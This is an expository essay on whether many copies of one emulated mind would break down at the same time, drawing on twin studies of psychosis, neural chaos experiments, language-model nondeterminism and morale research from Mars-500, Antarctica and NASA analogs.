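Probandwise concordance is the share of probands whose co-twin is also affected. Suppose a register contains 100 pairs with at least one ill twin, and both twins are ill in 25 of them. That makes 125 ill people, of whom 50 have an ill co-twin, so the probandwise concordance is 40% if the register found each of them independently. Counting pairs instead of people would give 25%. The probandwise figure is more useful here because it is the chance that a second person will be affected when one already is.

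*Concordance of positive, negative and disorganised psychotic syndromes in five twin samples* (Cardno, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) brought together 317 identical and 145 fraternal probandwise pairs. Three of the samples came from classic schizophrenia studies in Scandinavia and London, and two from later British studies of psychosis. For delusions combined with hallucinations, concordance was 37.7 to 41.4% in identical twins and 6.0 to 6.3% in fraternal twins. So when one identical twin has had both symptoms, the other usually has not, even though they have the same genes.

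The risk to the other copies may also depend on the kind of breakdown. In the sample from the register of London's Maudsley Hospital, concordance between identical twins was 55.1% when delusions and hallucinations came with disorganised symptoms such as incoherent speech, and 9.5% when they came without such symptoms. Cardno and colleagues treat this as provisional, because the link between disorganised symptoms and concordance was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing several symptoms. If it holds up, a breakdown in one copy would be much weaker evidence that the others were at risk if that copy had delusions but clear speech than if its speech was also incoherent.

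### How 40% fits with 80%

Cardno and colleagues also estimate a heritability of 81% for delusions with hallucinations. This is compatible with a concordance of 40% because the two numbers measure different things. Liability is a person's total susceptibility from all causes, and heritability here is the share of the variation in liability across a population that comes from genetic differences between people.

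The *liability-threshold model* connects the two. It assumes that liability follows a bell curve and that people fall ill if theirs is above a threshold. If 1% of people ever have the illness, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average, and people above it have an average liability of 2.67. If heritability is 80% and growing up together adds nothing, the liabilities of identical twins have a correlation of 0.8, so the co-twins of ill people average 0.8 × 2.67, or 2.13. This is slightly below the threshold, so fewer than half of co-twins are above it. The full calculation gives a concordance of 38%.

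If one of four identical sisters is ill, the same model gives a 16% chance that the other three are ill too, which is close to Rosenthal's one in six. This is the product of three chances. The second sister has a 38% chance of being ill, the third has a 59% chance if the first two are ill, and the fourth has a 71% chance if the first three are. A fifth Genain sister would have had a 77% chance. The chances rise because each sister who falls ill is further evidence that their shared liability is high, so using 38% for all three sisters would give too low a figure, only 5%.

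The operator of many copies would learn in the same way, even if the copies never communicated. One breakdown might be bad luck, but several would suggest that the template was highly vulnerable. The 38% is an average over many families. In the model, some ill people have genes that would make fewer than 10% of their identical siblings ill, while others have genes that would make more than 90% ill. Copies all come from one such person, so the average could be much too high or much too low for them.

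Critics of twin studies point out that identical twins spend more time together than fraternal twins, and that parents and teachers treat them more alike, so some of what looks genetic may be shared experience. Studies of adoptees and other relatives put the heritability of psychotic disorders closer to 60%. Cardno and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from new mutations that arise before an embryo splits, which identical twins share but the rest of the family doesn't. Copies would share those mutations too, so the twin figure is probably the better guide for them.

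### Bipolar disorder and depression

The numbers are similar for bipolar disorder, in which mania usually alternates with depression. In a nationwide Finnish sample, Kieseppä and colleagues (2004) found a concordance of 43% in identical twins and 6% in fraternal twins, and estimated its heritability at 93%. The sample was small, so the true concordance could be much higher or lower.

Major depression is much more common than schizophrenia and much less heritable. Kendler and colleagues (2006) estimated its heritability at 38% from a national register of Swedish twins. If one person in five has the illness at some time, the threshold model gives a concordance of about 37%, almost the same as for schizophrenia. But an unrelated person has a 20% risk of depression, so having an identical twin with depression less than doubles that risk, while having an identical twin with schizophrenia multiplies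 the risk of schizophrenia by almost 40.

Our solitary accountant's depression would therefore be weaker evidence about the other copies than psychosis would be, at least as far as genes are concerned. More would depend on what happened to each copy. Depression might still disable more copies in total, because so many people are prone to it.

### How close together twins fall ill

Concordance covers a whole lifetime, so two sisters who fall ill 30 years apart count the same as two who fall ill in the same week. Evidence about timing has to come from the ages at which twins became ill.

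Those ages are clearly related. *The genetic basis of onset age in schizophrenia* (Zhan, Sham and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of four twin studies in which the correlation between identical twins' ages at onset ranged from 0.57 to 0.86, with a weighted average of 0.68. A correlation of 1 would mean that one twin's age at onset determined the other's exactly, and 0 would mean that it gave no information. Ages at onset vary widely among patients. *Common genetic variants contribute to heritability of age at onset of schizophrenia* (Sada-Fuente, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 23 and a standard deviation of eight years in a sample of 4,740. Even with a correlation of 0.68, then, twins would often fall ill years apart. A later section works out what that implies for a million copies.

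The correlation comes only from pairs in which both twins fell ill. In most identical pairs where one twin has schizophrenia, the other is well, so there is no second age of onset to compare. Some of the well twins will fall ill after the researchers stop following them, so the pairs with the widest gaps tend to be left out and the correlation looks higher than it should.

*Monozygotic twins with early-onset schizophrenia and late-onset bipolar disorder* (O'Reilly, Torrey and colleagues, 2013) describes identical twins, one of whom became psychotic at 22. Researchers examined both at 31 and found no major disorder in the other twin, who had a profession and later raised a family. She became depressed at 48, and at 52 she became manic, with delusions and voices. A study that ended when the twins were 31 would have recorded her as healthy. The twins' diagnoses still differ, since one has schizophrenia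 and the other bipolar disorder, but both have had a psychotic breakdown.

Such long gaps are unusual. O'Reilly and colleagues cite follow-up studies in which most of the co-twins who fell ill did so within five years of the first twin. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience five years in less than two days.

Earlier detection also makes twins' ages at onset look closer than they are. When one twin is diagnosed, the family learns the signs and starts watching the other. Zhan and colleagues warn that doctors may therefore recognise the second twin's illness earlier. Suppose twin sisters each decline for three years, as Nora did, and the second starts two years after the first. If doctors diagnose the first sister after three years of decline and the second after one, their recorded ages at onset will be identical.

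A study of 788 affected pairs from the Danish twin register, which Zhan and colleagues summarise, found that ages at onset were closer in identical twins than in fraternal twins. Some of this closeness is probably real, because families presumably watch a fraternal co-twin too. Earlier detection alone would explain the difference only if they watched identical co-twins more closely. The same study found a much stronger family risk when the illness began before 22, so an early breakdown in one twin is a worse sign for the other than a late one.

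Twins have the same birthday, so twins who fall ill at the same age also fall ill on the same date. Copies that fall ill at the same subjective age do so on the same date only if they start together and run at the same speed.

### Breaking down at random

Most researchers attribute the differences between identical twins to their separate experiences. *A Novel Model of Schizophrenia Age-of-Onset Data Challenges the Conventional Interpretations* (Kramer and Hong, 2013), by a physicist and a psychiatrist, takes a minority view and compares twins to atoms of uranium-238. The atoms are identical, but half decay within 4.5 billion years and half do not, and nothing outside an atom determines when it decays.

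In their model, about 1% of people are born susceptible to schizophrenia. A susceptible person falls ill once 16 changes have occurred in the brain, each at a random time and in any order. In the version that best fits hospital records for American men, 15 of the changes take 8.6 years on average and the other takes 35. A susceptible man would have a 36% chance of falling ill by age 30, 59% by 40 and 81% by 60. The identical twin of a patient is always susceptible, so concordance would rise with age in the same way and approach 100% in twins who lived long enough.

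Kramer and Hong's best evidence is that the children of twins with schizophrenia had a 16.8% risk of the illness, while the children of their unaffected identical co-twins had a 17.4% risk. The unaffected twins evidently carried the vulnerability and passed it on. But the threshold model also predicts this, since identical twins have the same genes to pass on whether or not they become ill.

Other evidence counts against the model. Four of the samples Cardno and colleagues used had long follow-up, and concordance in them was still close to 40%. The model also treats the twins' changes as independent and gives everyone of the same sex the same average rates, so one twin's age at onset should give almost no information about the other's, but the observed correlation is 0.68. Kramer and Hong could fix this by letting the rates differ between families, but inherited rates would then influence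 when people fall ill, and the timing in identical twins would depend less on chance.

If Kramer and Hong were right, every copy of a susceptible template would eventually break down, but each at its own random time, so an employer could plan for the losses.

### What copies share and twins do not

Copies would probably be more alike at the start than identical twins are. Twins have the same genes, but each has had separate infections, friendships and humiliations, and their brains have developed differently by chance. Copies would have one history and one brain state up to the moment of copying. In the twin models, about 20% of the variation in liability to schizophrenia comes from things that happen to one twin and not the other. Copies would share any of these that happened before the scan, such as a head injury at 12.

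For copies of someone scanned in good health at 50, a lifetime concordance includes many years of risk that are already over.

Copies may share less of their surroundings after copying than twins do after conception. Twins share a womb, and usually a home and a school well into their teens, whereas an employer could send one copy to an audit firm and another to a submarine. This difference may not matter much, because the best estimate for the effect of shared surroundings on psychosis in the Maudsley sample was zero. That suggests the twins were alike because of their genes and different because of their individual experiences. Copies would also have individual experiences, even if they worked at neighbouring desks.

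## How quickly identical minds become different

### Copies that never part

Copies with identical input stay identical only if the software is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and input always produce the same result. The input must match in every detail, including when each remark or figure arrives and what time the office clock shows.

Simulated noise would not necessarily make the copies diverge. Signals between living neurons often fail to get across, and an emulation would probably imitate this with pseudorandom numbers, which a formula generates from a starting number called a seed. Copies with the same seed would have the same failures in the same order, but different seeds would make them diverge at the first failure that only one of them had.

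An operator could use determinism to investigate a breakdown. If the firm had recorded a copy's input and seed, the operator could restart it from its last save and watch the same breakdown again. The operator could then change one thing at a time, such as a piece of bad news, and see whether the copy still broke down, which no psychiatrist can do with a patient. These reruns would also put the copy through the breakdown repeatedly.

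Since useful copies get different input, what matters is how fast a small difference grows, and which parts of the mind it reaches.

### A gap that doubles

In a chaotic system, the gap between two almost identical states grows by the same factor in equal periods of time. A gap of size *d* that doubles every *T* seconds grows to *d* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* seconds. Suppose two brain states differ by one part in a billion and the gap doubles every ten milliseconds. Thirty doublings multiply the gap by about a billion, so the states are completely different after 0.3 seconds. If they started a thousand times closer, this would take only ten more doublings, or another 0.1 seconds.

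The gap stops growing when it is as large as the system allows, as a piece of arithmetic shows. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeat. Here are two sequences that start 0.001 apart:

| Step | First sequence | Second sequence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.864 | 0.064 |
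| 9 | 0.400 | 0.912 | 0.512 |

By step 9, knowing the first sequence no longer helps predict the second. But both stay between 0 and 1, and both average 0.5 in the long run. If brains behave like this, two copies' momentary states could soon be unrelated even though their temperaments remain the same.

### One extra spike

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues measured how much difference one extra spike makes in the whisker area of a rat's cortex. They injected tiny currents into 40 neurons in anaesthetised rats and counted how often a current caused an extra spike. From this they estimated that a typical signal from one neuron has a 1.9% chance of making a neuron that receives it fire an extra spike. Each neuron connects to about 1,500 others, so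 one extra spike should cause about 28 more. If each of those caused another 28, there would be 17 million extra spikes after five rounds.

The growth stops long before that, because some of the extra spikes come from neurons that inhibit others, and the effects begin to cancel out. The figure of 28 was also calculated from averages, with a margin of error of 13 either way. But London and colleagues then triggered single spikes in ten neurons, 13,000 times in all, while a probe recorded nearby cells. Firing rose slightly, by about as much as they had predicted, and the effect lasted more than 50 milliseconds.

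Awake mice show the same sensitivity. In *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025) used light to add a few spikes to one neuron at a time. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbouring neurons they recorded were firing more. A computer could identify the stimulated neuron from the other neurons' activity with about 60% accuracy, but this information faded soon after the stimulation ended.

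London and colleagues conclude that a brain this sensitive does not depend on the exact timing of every spike. Since it works reliably even though single spikes keep changing its detailed activity, it probably carries its information in something those changes don't affect, such as the average firing rate of a large group of neurons. The rats' detailed brain activity changed within milliseconds, but that is no reason to think their temperaments changed, and neither experiment measured anything as slow as mood or character.

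### Starting the same piece of cortex twice

In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) simulated a small piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million connections (synapses) between them. They saved the model's state and resumed it twice, with different random numbers for the noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the difference in neuron voltages between the two runs was more than half the difference between two unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, the researchers could no longer detect that the two runs had started from the same saved state.

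Most of this speed came from unreliable synapses, but the runs also diverged without noise. When Nolte and colleagues fixed the random numbers and added one spike to one neuron, the two runs still diverged, but more slowly. Even a current so weak that it moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually made the runs diverge.

The researchers then gave both runs the same input, a recording of the signals that reach a rat's cortex when its whiskers move. The voltages of individual neurons diverged about as quickly as before, but the activity of the whole piece of cortex looked almost identical in the two runs well after that. A shared event can therefore produce nearly the same large-scale response at the same moment in two networks that no longer match in detail. A small piece of rat cortex responding to whisker signals is very different from a million copies of an accountant hearing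 that their daughter has died, but the result shows that chaos alone need not stop the copies from reacting together.

Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, also found this difference between detail and overall activity in a simpler mathematical model. When they removed a single spike from a simulated network, its detailed state became unrecognisable within milliseconds. The network made up for the missing spike with about one extra spike, and its overall firing rate hardly changed. Small enough disturbances died out completely, but larger networks could absorb only smaller disturbances, so a network as large as a human brain might absorb very little.

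The speed of divergence may depend on the emulator as well as the person. *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024) reports that how abruptly a neuron begins a spike fundamentally changes the chaos in a large network. Builders who simplified the simulated neurons to save money might therefore produce copies that drift apart faster or slower than the original brain would suggest.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

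Researchers can run the same language model a thousand times and compare what it does. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally choosing among the likely tokens with some randomness. With the randomness off, it always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test of this on a large model from the Qwen family. The researchers turned off random sampling and gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference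 was only in wording.

The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. For example, if it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the server divides up long sums. The same question can therefore get slightly different scores when the server is busy.

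Many engineers had blamed the variation on processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such hardware and got exactly the same result each time. The calculation is deterministic for a given batch of requests, but users can't see or control which other requests are in their batch.

A later experiment supports this explanation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) found that repeating a run under the same conditions never changed the model's preferred token. Increasing the batch from one request to 32 changed it at 62 of 32,640 steps, and in every case the two highest scores were almost tied. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found such changes at between 0.3% and 1.3% of steps in five models. Small rates add up over a long answer. If each token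 had an independent 0.5% chance of changing, 39% of answers would have changed within 100 tokens and more than 99% within 1,000. In practice, near-ties occur at particular places in a text, which would explain why all the Feynman answers stayed identical for so long.

These models diverge suddenly rather than by steady doubling. Chu and colleagues compared the internal state that a model stores as it reads and writes with that of a reference run. The gap stayed small and level until the first changed token, then jumped to between 12 and 82 times its previous size in a single step. While two runs choose the same tokens, they continue the same text and the rounding differences do not build up. Once one has written "Queens" and the other "New York", they have different texts to continue. Speaking the same words would not be enough to keep two emulated brains alike, because so much of a brain's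 state is never expressed in speech.

The remedy is to make the computer add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers. In a speed test on a smaller model, the faster version of the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted the approach.

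Calculating with more digits also reduces divergence. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test on mathematics problems in which more than 90% of a model's answers diverged at low precision, but only 2.2% did at high precision. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changes at high precision, but estimate that it needs about twice the memory and computing.

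An employer of emulated workers might face the same choice. If the emulator ran on similar hardware, copies with the same input and seed could still drift apart because some servers were busier than others. The employer would have to pay extra to keep them identical, and would have little reason to do so.

Copies may stay alike longer in some states than in others. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) repeatedly fed a model a blend of all its possible next tokens instead of a single chosen one. Depending on the settings, the loop either wandered chaotically or settled into repeating a phrase. Jones ran each loop twice, changing only how the computer grouped the requests. The text differed between runs in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 repeating ones. Language models do not normally write this way, and the process is even less like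 how a brain works. But some breakdowns are repetitive, like that of the accountant who checks one column of figures all day. If brains have anything like these repeating loops, copies could become more alike as they broke down.

### The same question every few minutes

People with transient global amnesia suddenly stop forming lasting memories, then recover. According to the *Guideline "Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)" of the German Society of Neurology*, an episode lasts six to eight hours on average, and during it people retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds. If each memory lasted only that long, a person would start afresh between 120 and 720 times in a six-hour episode.

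Patients remain alert, know who they are, and can reason and speak normally. *Forgetting the Unforgettable*, a clinical review, lists typical questions they ask, such as "What time is it?" and "How did I get here?" The patient forgets the answer and asks again. A case report, *Transient Global Amnesia Associated with an Acute Infarction at the Cingulate Gyrus*, calls this behaviour stereotyped.

This is the closest human case to restarting a copy from the same save, as Shulman's operator would do for every task. The match is imperfect because the patient's brain never returns to an earlier state. Judging by the experiments on cortex, its detailed activity will be completely different each time the patient asks the question. The patient asks it again anyway because the same person, with the same old memories, is back in the same puzzling situation.

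These medical descriptions show that patients repeat a question, but not how closely the wording matches each time. Different patients also ask much the same things, as almost anyone would if they were in a hospital and didn't know why. The repetition therefore reflects the situation as much as the person. A strange or frightening enough situation might produce the same first reaction in copies of many different templates. Patients also seem troubled during an episode, so a copy that repeatedly woke to the same bad news might be upset in much the same way each time.

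### Forty mice in one enclosure

Lasting differences in behaviour take longer to appear. In a 2013 study, Freund and colleagues kept forty genetically identical mice together for months in one large, complex enclosure. *Social Determinants of Inter-Individual Variability and Vulnerability*, a review of such research, reports that the mice came to differ significantly in how much they explored and how evenly they covered the territory. The mice that roamed more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory.

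*Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* describes a later experiment in which genetically identical mice lived in an enclosure called Souris City. The mice grew steadily less alike in where they spent their time and how long they spent alone. Each mouse's habits were fairly consistent, so the differences between mice were more than day-to-day variation.

*Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* proposes that small differences reinforce themselves. A mouse that explores slightly more has more varied experiences, which change its brain in ways that make it explore even more. Copies might diverge in the same way. If one copy of an accountant happened to make a friend in the first week, it might become more sociable and make others, while the copy next to it got used to eating lunch alone. After a few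 years, only the second copy might be at risk of the depression that isolation once caused in the original.

However, genetically identical animals do not begin life with identical brains. *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* found that stable differences between individual fish accounted for about 30% of the variation in their behaviour, even though the fish had the same genes and almost the same upbringing. Fish with no social experience differed from one another as much as fish with 7 or 28 days of it. Some of the differences among the mice may also have existed, in a small way, before they entered the enclosure. Copies would start without any such differences, so they might take longer to diverge.

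Mouse months are hard to convert into human years. A laboratory mouse lives for about two years, so a few months is a substantial part of its life. Roaming is also a habit, and a mouse's habits could change without affecting how likely it is to break down under stress.

### Different thoughts, the same breaking point

Copies of an emulated mind would therefore diverge at several speeds. Their detailed activity could differ in less than a second, and their memories would differ after the first separate conversation. But these new memories would remain a small part of the total for a long time. If the original was 50 when scanned, a copy that had worked for a subjective year would still share 98% of its life with every other copy.

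Nobody has measured how fast the copies' dispositions and vulnerabilities would diverge. It seems reasonable to guess that this would take years in ordinary life, since identical twins still have strongly correlated risks of schizophrenia after decades of separate experiences. One terrible day could change a copy much faster, but it would affect only the copies that experienced it.

At 1,000 times human speed, ten subjective years take less than four days. An employer worried about simultaneous breakdown could make its workforce more varied by letting the copies lead separate lives for those four days. Copies that start from the template each morning and end the same day would never become varied in this way. A million of them could be thinking about different things and still have the same weaknesses.

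Whether different thoughts protect the copies from breaking down together depends on what causes the breakdown. Suppose the numbers in the two sequences above measure the strain on two copies at each step, and a copy breaks down when its total strain reaches 500. The first copy breaks down at step 1,000 and the second at step 999. Their strain stopped matching before step 10, but the small differences average out. A difference in workload would add up instead. If the second copy's job were 10% harder, making each of its numbers 10% larger, it would break down at step 909.

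Suppose instead that a copy breaks down the first time its strain exceeds 0.99. The second copy breaks down at step 33, but the first never does, because its strain cycles through 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 forever. When the danger is a rare state of mind, a tiny initial difference can determine which copies reach it and when.

Our accountant could break down in either way. Depression after months alone is probably more like the running total, so copies in equally solitary offices could become depressed at about the same time, whatever they had been thinking about. Suddenly becoming convinced that the figures are messages might require an unlucky combination of tiredness, mood and a particular column of numbers. Copies would encounter that combination at different times, and many might never encounter it.

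## Crews in isolation and the fall in morale after the midpoint

If depression accumulates during isolation, people who enter isolation on the same day might become depressed at about the same time. Crews at polar stations, on submarines and in simulated space missions offer a rough test, because they often enter together and know in advance when they will leave.

In a 1991 book chapter, Bechtel and Berning proposed that a confined crew's mood and cohesion fall just after the midpoint of a mission, however long the mission is. They called this the *third-quarter phenomenon*. Dunn Rosenberg, Jannasch and colleagues (2022) summarise the usual explanation in *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions*. By the midpoint the novelty has worn off, but a long wait remains. In the last quarter, people cheer up because the end is in sight.

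If this is right, a copy's morale would depend more on what fraction of its expected term had passed than on the number of days alone. A copy with a term of 400 subjective days would be at risk from about day 200 to day 300, and a copy with a term of 100 days from about day 50 to day 75. If a firm starts a million copies together with 400-day terms, they all reach day 200 together. At 1,000 times human speed, that happens 4.8 hours after the start, and the third quarter lasts 2.4 hours.

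Starting the copies at different times would help less if their terms all ended on the same day. If the first and last copies started 100 days apart, their midpoints would be only 50 days apart, because the last copy would have a shorter term. The expected term can also change. If the firm extends a 400-day term to 600 days, a copy on day 300 is back at the midpoint, and one announcement could do this to every copy at once.

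### Six men and 520 days

The effect had plenty of time to appear in Mars-500, a simulated flight to Mars. From 3 June 2010 to 4 November 2011, six men lived in a sealed 550-cubic-metre chamber at the Institute for Biomedical Problems in Moscow. Russia chose three of them, the European Space Agency two and China one, and their average age was 32. They worked five days a week on maintenance and experiments, with no daylight or seasons. For most of the mission, messages to and from mission control took as long as they would on a real flight.

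*Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) reports on the crew's mood and sleep. Each week, every man filled in questionnaires about depression, mood and conflict, rated his stress and fatigue, and took a three-minute attention test. He also wore a wrist monitor that recorded his movements throughout. The crew completed every questionnaire over the 74 weeks.

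Basner and colleagues divided the mission into four quarters of 130 days. These are some of the crew's average scores, on scales from 0 to 100 where higher is worse:

| Measure | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Confusion | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Tiredness | 23.5 | 27.3 | 26.3 | 24.3 |
| Physical exhaustion | 23.4 | 20.5 | 20.4 | 18.0 |

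Basner and colleagues found no third-quarter phenomenon in any of their results. The depression scores resemble that pattern, since they doubled after the midpoint and then eased slightly, but the easing was not statistically significant. The other measures followed different patterns.

One man, called *e* in the paper, accounted for 93% of the crew's total depression score. He averaged 12.1 over the mission, while the other five men averaged 0, 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.5. His score must have roughly doubled in the second half to raise the crew's average as much as it did. He was mildly depressed in only seven of the 74 weeks and moderately depressed in one.

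The crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and eight with one another, and 85% of these reports came from two men, *e* and one other. Conflicts with mission control peaked in the 30 days around the simulated landing on Mars. The landing was close to the midpoint, so anyone looking only at the dates could mistake the effects of an unusual month for those of being halfway through.

The second man who reported many conflicts had insomnia that got worse as the mission went on. He slept about six and a half hours a night and made 64% of the crew's lapses on the attention test. A third man napped during the day, and a fourth lived on a 25-hour cycle. The remaining two showed no disturbance of mood, behaviour or sleep. On average, stable differences between the men accounted for 55% of the variation in their answers.

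Some of those differences in depression scores may reflect how much the men were willing to admit. Before the mission, they took a test of how much people exaggerate their good qualities. *e* scored 25 out of 100, and the others scored between 56 and 81. Three men reported no symptoms of depression in 74 weeks, although the questionnaire asks about ordinary complaints such as tiredness and irritability. On a separate scale, one of those three rated himself among the most tired of the crew.

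All six men completed the mission, and Basner and colleagues found no major behavioural emergencies. Nobody clearly broke down in the sense used here, though the man with insomnia lost some of his normal alertness. Mars-500 is evidence about low morale, which may or may not follow the same timetable as a breakdown.

### Antarctica, orbit and a dome in Hawaii

The largest body of evidence comes from Antarctica and counts against the original claim. Hawkes and Norris's *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel* (2017) combined 21 studies with 1,826 participants. Negative mood did not peak in August and September, the third quarter of the deployment. Mood was also worse at the start than at the end in both summer and winter deployments.

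In a review, *The third-quarter phenomenon in Antarctic personnel*, Wilson (2011) had already suggested a looser version, in which a period of discomfort often comes in the second half of a stay, usually in the third quarter, but may last longer. A group average could hide such periods if people had them at different times, for example if half the staff were miserable in May and the other half in September. In *Mood fluctuation in Antarctic expeditioners*, Hawkes, Norris and colleagues questioned the long-standing assumption that everyone's mood follows much the same course, and used a statistical method to look for groups of people with different patterns.

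Research on space station crews also provides little evidence that morale falls after the midpoint. The psychiatrist Nick Kanas and colleagues studied crews on the Russian station Mir and the International Space Station. A later review, *Neuropsychological considerations for long-duration deep spaceflight*, reports no statistically significant third-quarter effect on mood or cohesion on either station. Space crews are small, however, so such studies could miss a modest effect.

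*The main phenomena of space crews' communication*, a study of cosmonauts' conversations with mission control, gives more support to the idea that morale falls after the midpoint. In the third quarter of flights lasting about six months, the cosmonauts' speech contained more signs that they were coping with stress. The study treats this only as a possible sign of a fall in morale. It also doesn't show that stress was overcoming the cosmonauts, since a crew could show more coping while its mood stayed the same.

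Researchers do not always use the term "third-quarter phenomenon" for the same pattern. *Independent and joint trajectories of depression and anxiety symptoms* followed Chinese sailors on a long voyage. In more than 70% of them, symptoms rose moderately during the first half and fell moderately during the second. The study calls this a third-quarter phenomenon, but these sailors were getting better when Bechtel and Berning would have expected them to get worse.

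Dunn Rosenberg and colleagues studied three crews of six who lived in a dome on the Mauna Loa volcano in Hawaii, one for 12 months and the others for eight. They used questionnaires, hair and urine samples, and wristband records for some of the crew. Trouble was most likely after the midpoint, as Bechtel and Berning had proposed, but the crews did not recover near the end and had ups and downs until they left.

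These studies make it plausible that the second half of a mission is often harder, but they don't establish a regular low point just after the middle. For copies with a 400-day term, morale could fall at any point in the last 200 subjective days, which take 4.8 hours of outside time at 1,000 times human speed.

### A second crew in Houston

NASA's latest year-long simulation, part of its Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog (CHAPEA) project, may eventually add better evidence. Four volunteers left a mock Mars habitat in Houston on 31 October 2026 after 378 days (Jspace News, *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends*, 2026). *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026) describes a year without windows, outside sounds or live calls to friends and family.

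NASA has so far released the crew's own accounts but no measurements of their mood. In NASA's podcast episode *CHAPEA 2* (2026), the crew spoke on day 200, 11 days after the midpoint. The medical officer thought the team was in "a sweet spot" and was glad that they still made one another laugh. The commander had programmed a different wake-up song for each of the 178 remaining days, so the crew knew how much time was left. Their good spirits are weak evidence against a third-quarter fall, because the third quarter had just begun and people may hide low morale on their employer's podcast.

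The crew also made that recording during a simulated two-week communications blackout. They had no contact with mission control or their families, and they stopped their simulated Mars walks. The first CHAPEA crew had a similar blackout, and NASA repeated the conditions to compare how the two crews responded. If both blackouts came near the midpoint, researchers won't be able to tell from the comparison whether a change in mood came from the blackout or from being halfway through.

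Suzanne Bell, who leads NASA's behavioural health and performance laboratory, said in another episode of NASA's podcast that the agency needed a second crew because researchers who had seen only one could waste effort on a problem peculiar to those four people. A second crew reduces that risk, but eight people are still too few to establish when morale usually falls.

### What would carry over to copies

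An expected end date could affect copies much as it affects people, because a copy would understand how long it had agreed to work. *Human social isolation and stress*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which people who expected 20 days of isolation were more prone to anxiety and stress than people who expected four. This supports an effect of the expected length, but not of the midpoint in particular. An employer could give copies terms of different lengths or with no fixed end, though a copy might find having no fixed end worse.

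An operator could test whether the expected term or the time already spent caused the fall in morale. Half the copies would expect to work for 200 days and half for 400, under otherwise identical conditions. If position in the term matters, the 200-day group should become unhappy soon after day 100 and the 400-day group soon after day 200. If only elapsed time matters, both groups should become unhappy on about the same day.

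The Hawaiian crews come close to this experiment. Dunn Rosenberg and colleagues put the start of the difficult period at roughly six months, which is halfway through a 12-month mission but three-quarters of the way through an eight-month one. This fits an explanation based on elapsed time better than one based on position in the term, although the six-month figure is approximate and there were only three crews.

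In Antarctica, the third quarter of a year-long stay comes soon after the darkest part of winter, which makes it hard to separate the effects of darkness from those of time in isolation. The University of Manchester's *Antarctic researchers enter a state of 'psychological hibernation', study finds* reports that psychological changes there are most pronounced around midwinter. Darkness arrives on the same date for everyone at a station, whatever their contract. Copies would have no winter unless someone simulated one, but an emulated brain might still respond to light, so a badly chosen lighting scheme used in every virtual office could affect all the copies.

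The problem of monotony would apply more directly to copies. *Self-management of health dilemmas among Chinese distant-water fishing vessel crew* quotes a crew member who began to feel depressed after 13 to 15 months, when everyone had watched all the videos and read all the novels on board. Copies would start with the same tastes and would already have read the same books, so if they all had the same library, they would probably choose many of the same titles and run out at about the same time. The employer could remedy this cheaply by giving them more books.

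Lost sleep can also build up over a mission, as it did for the man with insomnia on Mars-500. Whether this would happen to copies depends on whether the emulation needs sleep and how its employer schedules it. If the emulation reproduces the original's body clock, copies might lose sleep at the same time. The Mars-500 crewmember with the 25-hour cycle went to bed about an hour later each day and often slept while the others were awake. If a million copies of him lived in rooms without daylight, their sleep times would at first shift at the same rate, so they would all be sleepy in the middle of the same working days.

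Conflict depends more on who is in the crew. Basner and colleagues describe an earlier Moscow simulation in which one participant left on day 63 of a planned 110, just after the midpoint, but the likely reason was a conflict between crewmembers at a New Year's celebration. Copies working alone would have no colleagues to quarrel with. If a whole team were copied, each copy of the team would begin with the same tensions, so many of them might quarrel at around the same stage even if distress never spread between teams.

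### The same man, a million times

The six men in Mars-500 shared their surroundings and an end date, but they reacted to the 520 days of confinement in different ways. This makes it unlikely that such confinement would affect everyone the same way. However, the men also had different minds, so their varied reactions do not show that copies of one man would differ as much.

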